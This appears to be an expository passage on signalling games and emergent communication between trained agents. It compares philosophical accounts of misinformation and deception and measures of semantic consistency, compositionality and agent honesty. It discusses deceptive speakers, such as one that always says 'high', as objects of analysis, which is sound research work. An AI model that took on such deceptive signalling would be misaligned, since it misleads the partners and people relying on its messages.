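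Lewis suggested that the difference between a report and an instruction depends on which agent deliberates, and *Evolutionary Explanations of Indicatives and Imperatives* (Huttegger, 2007) explores whether even very simple signalling games can contain this difference. In trained agents, one can check whether a symbol stays tied to the speaker's situation or to the listener's act when the context changes. The match-or-oppose listener hears A whenever the speaker is going to the opera, but goes to the opera itself only under some payoffs. A is then easier to read as a report, because it always goes with the same plan by the speaker but not with the same act by the listener. A symbol that the speaker sent for many different reasons but that always produced the same act would be more like an instruction.

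### Why information might not be enough

The amount of information in a message doesn't identify what the message is about. Two symbols might each carry 0.693 nats, one about the weather and the other about a treasure. Skyrms's list of changes in probability deals with this, but Godfrey-Smith argues that a receiver needs to know how the world probably is, not how the probabilities have changed. If the chance of rain is normally 50% and today's forecast is 50%, the forecast changes nothing but still has content. He suggests using the list of probabilities after the signal, which for "high" is 2/3 and 1/3. Publishing this list next to the score gives readers much more to interpret.

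Error is harder to explain if a signal's meaning is just what it correlates with. In a quarter of all rounds, the multiplier is 0.5 and the speaker sends "high", and those rounds help determine that correlation. "High" then means that the multiplier is probably 3.5 but may be 0.5, so it isn't false when the multiplier is 0.5. The problem is worse if a speaker always sends "high", because the message then carries no information and, on this account, could never be a lie.

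A message can also carry information without doing any good. Shea and colleagues point out that a signal has the same informational content even if the receiver always responds with the worst possible act. A code may also work for only one pair of agents, as Chauhan and Bera found when they swapped partners between training runs. That alone doesn't make the codes meaningless, since two people who speak different languages would also fail to understand each other.

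### Accounts that leave room for error

For Skyrms, a signal contains misinformation if it lowers the probability of the actual state or raises the probability of any other state. It is deceptive if this happens systematically and benefits the sender at the receiver's expense.

This definition is too broad, as one of Skyrms's own examples shows. There are three equally likely states, and the sender uses one message for states 1 and 2 and another for state 3. After the shared message, the receiver chooses a compromise act that gives the sender a payoff of 10 and the receiver 8. If the receiver knew which of the two states it was in, it would choose an act that gave it 10 and the sender only 2. In state 1, the shared message raises the probability of state 2 from 1/3 to 1/2, so Skyrms calls it deception. Godfrey-Smith replies that the message means "state 1 or state 2", which is true, so the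 sender is withholding information but not deceiving anyone.

Fallis and Peter Lewis agree in *Toward a Formal Analysis of Deceptive Signaling*, and give the example of a ball under one of three cups. If you lift the third cup and find nothing, the probability that the ball is under each of the other two rises to 1/2, including the empty one. Yet you have learned something and have not been misled. They therefore count a signal as misleading only if it makes the receiver's probabilities less accurate overall.

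They also argue that a benefit to the sender must explain why the sender keeps sending the misleading signal. In one of their games, a misleading signal earns the sender 4. Skyrms's test counts this as a benefit because the sender would get 0 if the receiver knew the truth. But the sender would earn 12 from a different signal that carries no information, so the misleading one may be an accident.

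Female *Photuris* fireflies imitate the mating signal of another species and eat the males that respond. Once the system has settled down, the signal raises the probability of a mate and of a predator by the same factor, and it correctly rules out the possibility that neither is there. Fallis and Lewis therefore accept the awkward consequence that, on their view, the signal isn't deceptive. Godfrey-Smith instead distinguishes uses that maintain a signalling system from uses that exploit it. Males keep responding because the signal often leads to a mate, and the response would disappear if predators used the signal too often, so he counts the predators' use as deceptive.

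Shea and colleagues turned this idea into a definition of what they call functional content. It applies only when some process of selection keeps the sender and receiver at an equilibrium, and only to a message that the receiver treats differently from at least one other. The calculation then has these steps:

1. Find each agent's baseline, its average payoff if the receiver takes the single act that is best for it without signals.
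2. List the states in which the sender uses the message.
3. Keep the states where the receiver's response gives both agents more than their baseline.
4. Weight each of these by its probability given the message and by the smaller of the two agents' gains, and rescale the weights to add up to 1.

In their main example of deception, males signal their quality and females decide whether to mate. Mating pays a female 2 with a high-quality male and 0 with a low-quality one, while refusing pays 1. High-quality males always send the "high quality" signal and low-quality males sometimes do, so that half of its senders are of each kind. Females accept half the time. Their average payoff after the signal is 1.5 with high-quality males and 0.5 with the others, against a baseline of 1. The functional content is therefore "high quality", even though the signal carries no information that would rule out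 low quality. A low-quality male that sends it sends something false. If the female accepts, this is deception, and if she refuses, it is only attempted deception. (The signal costs the males something to send, so it isn't cheap talk.)

These accounts can disagree about the same lie. The table applies them to "high" in the public goods game when the multiplier is actually 0.5:

| Speaker | Probability of 0.5, before and after "high" | Does "high" make the listener's probabilities less accurate? | Functional content of "high" |
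|---|---|---|---|
| Lies half the time at 0.5 | 0.50, then 0.33 | Yes | None, because the speaker would gain by lying more |
| Always "high" | 0.50, then 0.50 | No | "The multiplier is 3.5", which is false |

The speaker that always says "high" and the trusting listener are in equilibrium. The speaker would lose the listener's cooperation by saying "low", and the listener earns 7.5 coins on average whichever action it takes. Cooperation gives both agents more than their baseline only at 3.5, so 3.5 is the functional content. But the equilibrium is fragile because the listener's payoffs are exactly tied.

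So as the speaker goes from lying half the time to always lying, "high" stops being misleading on Fallis and Lewis's test and becomes false on Shea and colleagues' definition. Anyone who calls a trained agent deceptive should therefore say which account they are using. Requiring an equilibrium is a serious restriction for agents still in training. *Propositional content in signalling systems* (Birch, 2014) relaxes it by using the information a signal would carry at the nearest equilibrium where each state has its own signal. This allows false content away from equilibrium, but the public goods game with two multipliers has no equilibrium of that kind, because the speaker always wants cooperation.

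Shea and colleagues acknowledge further gaps, such as games where a message benefits the sender in one state and the receiver in another. They regard both kinds of content as much simpler than meanings in human language, and possibly only precursors to them.

### Messages that group unlike things

Success at a task might seem to be better evidence of meaning than information is. But agents can succeed at a referential game with messages that group inputs arbitrarily. Ben Zion, Carmeli and colleagues (2024), in *Semantics and Spatiality of Emergent Communication*, a paper presented at NeurIPS, propose a minimum requirement for meaningful messages. A code is semantically consistent if two random inputs with the same message are, on average, closer together than two random inputs overall. This is equivalent to

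average over messages of Var(X | m) < Var(X),

where X is the input.

Suppose the inputs are the numbers 1, 2, 9 and 10, all equally likely, and the speaker has two messages:

| Code | Information about the input (nats) | Correct choices between two candidates | Variance within messages |
|---|---|---|---|
| A for 1 and 2, B for 9 and 10 | 0.693 | 75% | 0.25 |
| A for 1 and 10, B for 2 and 9 | 0.693 | 75% | 16.25 |

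The overall variance is 16.25, so the upper code is semantically consistent and the lower one isn't. Information and accuracy don't distinguish them. In both, the other candidate shares the target's message half the time, and the listener then has to guess. (The requirement is lenient. A code that grouped 1 with 9 and 2 with 10 would pass with a variance of 16.)

With more messages, accuracy can approach 100% no matter how the speaker groups the inputs. If the speaker assigns inputs at random to 100 equally common messages, the other candidate has the same message only 1% of the time. A listener that has learned the assignment has to guess only in those rounds, so it is right 99.5% of the time. It can do this without learning what the inputs that share a message have in common.

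Ben Zion and colleagues prove a general version of this. In a referential game, which they call the discrimination task, the best achievable score depends only on how often the speaker uses each message. Any code that uses a finite set of messages equally often is optimal, so some optimal codes aren't semantically consistent. In the reconstruction task, the listener reconstructs the input and is penalized by the squared distance from the original. Its best response to a message is the average of the inputs that share it, and the remaining penalty is the variance among inputs that share a message. Every optimal code is therefore semantically consistent, provided that a semantically consistent code is available. Both results assume that the listener can learn any response.

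They also trained agents on two sets of images, Shapes (single coloured objects) and MNIST (handwritten digits). Messages had four symbols from a vocabulary of ten. For comparison, they shuffled the images between messages while keeping the number of images per message the same:

| Images and task | Accuracy with 41 candidates | Variance within messages | Variance after shuffling | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
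| Shapes, reconstruction | 32% | 1,334 | 2,555 | 48% |
| Shapes, discrimination | 62% | 2,280 | 2,794 | 18% |
| Digits, reconstruction | 88% | 372 | 1,030 | 64% |
| Digits, discrimination | 79% | 1,226 | 1,785 | 31% |
| Digits, discrimination against other digits only | 87% | 1,382 | 1,822 | 24% |

On Shapes, the agents trained to discriminate were about twice as accurate as those trained to reconstruct, but their messages grouped the images much less consistently. Still, all the trained codes grouped images more consistently than shuffled ones. Ben Zion and colleagues have therefore shown that discrimination permits arbitrary groupings, but not that training usually produces them. Neural networks tend to treat similar inputs alike, which may add some consistency that the task doesn't require. The agents were also well short of optimal.

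The bottom row shows a weakness in the measure. These agents always had to tell the target from images of other digits. Of the three groups trained on digits, their messages had the largest improvement over shuffling in identifying the digit, yet the smallest reduction in variance. The measure assumes that distance between images reflects what a person would say the images mean. This is evidently a poor assumption for digits, and Ben Zion and colleagues list it among their limitations.

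### Whether the listener understands the parts of a message

The parts of a message such as "red dress" have their own meanings, so someone who doesn't know the word "red" still learns something from "dress". Freeborn uses a test by the philosopher Travis LaCroix to check whether this is true of agents in signalling games. There are four equally likely outfits: a red dress, a blue dress, a red suit and a blue suit. One sender signals the garment, another signals the colour, and the receiver has to name the outfit. Once the agents coordinate perfectly, the colour sender starts sending "rouge" instead of "red".

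A receiver that interpreted each signal in "rouge dress" separately could still identify the garment from "dress". The message pair would carry one bit (0.693 nats) instead of two in the half of all rounds that involve red, so the average loss would be half a bit. The standard receiver loses a full bit on average because it has a separate urn for each pair of signals and none for "dress" alone. "Rouge dress" is therefore a new message and carries no information about the receiver's act.

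An observer who looked only at the speakers would miss this. Each of their signals has one stable use, which raises the context independence score, and the receiver responds perfectly until the replacement.

Freeborn then built receivers that pass the test. One learns a response to each individual signal and combines these responses with a rule that strongly favours the act with the most support. Another learns about both individual signals and pairs of signals, but it passes only if it treats an unfamiliar signal as unrelated to the familiar one beside it. With a different starting rule for new signals, it loses the full bit again. The result therefore depends partly on what the modeller builds in, although Freeborn argues that these receivers are simply more general learners.

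### What changes when agents use ordinary words

When agents use ordinary words, an investigator doesn't have to infer the meaning from their behaviour. Error is clearly defined, so the share of rounds in which an agent's words match its actions can serve as a measure of honesty.

A high share of matches can result from habit alone. An agent that announces the opera in 90% of rounds and goes there in 90%, with no connection between the two, still matches its announcement in 82% of rounds (0.81 for the opera and 0.01 for the fight). Shuffling the announcements across rounds gives the right baseline. A mismatch is also ambiguous, because the agent may have changed its plan after reading a reply. Comparing the act with what the agent would have done just after its announcement would help distinguish a changed plan from a false announcement.

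The check also assumes that the agents still use words with their ordinary meanings. Two agents trained together for long enough could come to use "opera" as a private signal for something else. And the check covers only statements specific enough to be false, so it would miss most of the vague talk in the *Among Us* games.

### Tests that would strengthen the case

Testing agents with new partners is more informative if the partners can learn first. An investigator can train a new listener on a small sample of the speaker's messages and then test it on inputs it hasn't seen. In the example with four numbers, a listener that has learned A for 1 and B for 9 might guess that 2 is also A. It would be right with the semantically consistent code and wrong with the other. With an arbitrary code, the new listener would have to memorise every input.

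Testing agents in new situations can show what their messages describe. Ben Zion and colleagues cite an experiment in which agents trained to discriminate between images also did extremely well with random noise. Their messages probably described features of the images that a person wouldn't recognise, such as patterns of pixels. Researchers can also keep the messages and change the task, for example by asking a new listener to name an object's colour when the agents have only learned to pick out the object. Ben Zion and colleagues cite earlier work showing that mutual information isn't enough to predict whether a code will transfer to other tasks.

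An investigator can test whether a message has content by replacing it with a false one. In Treasure Hunt, the investigator could send the symbol for the left tunnel when the treasure is in the right one. If the collector goes left, it is responding to what the symbol normally indicates. This wouldn't settle whether the symbol is a report or an instruction, because "the treasure is on the left" and "go left" lead to the same move. To tell which it is, the investigator could use a collector that had also learned to avoid the treasure in some episodes, as the match-or-oppose listener learned to avoid its partner. If the collector went right when it received the left-tunnel symbol in those episodes, the symbol would be working as a report.
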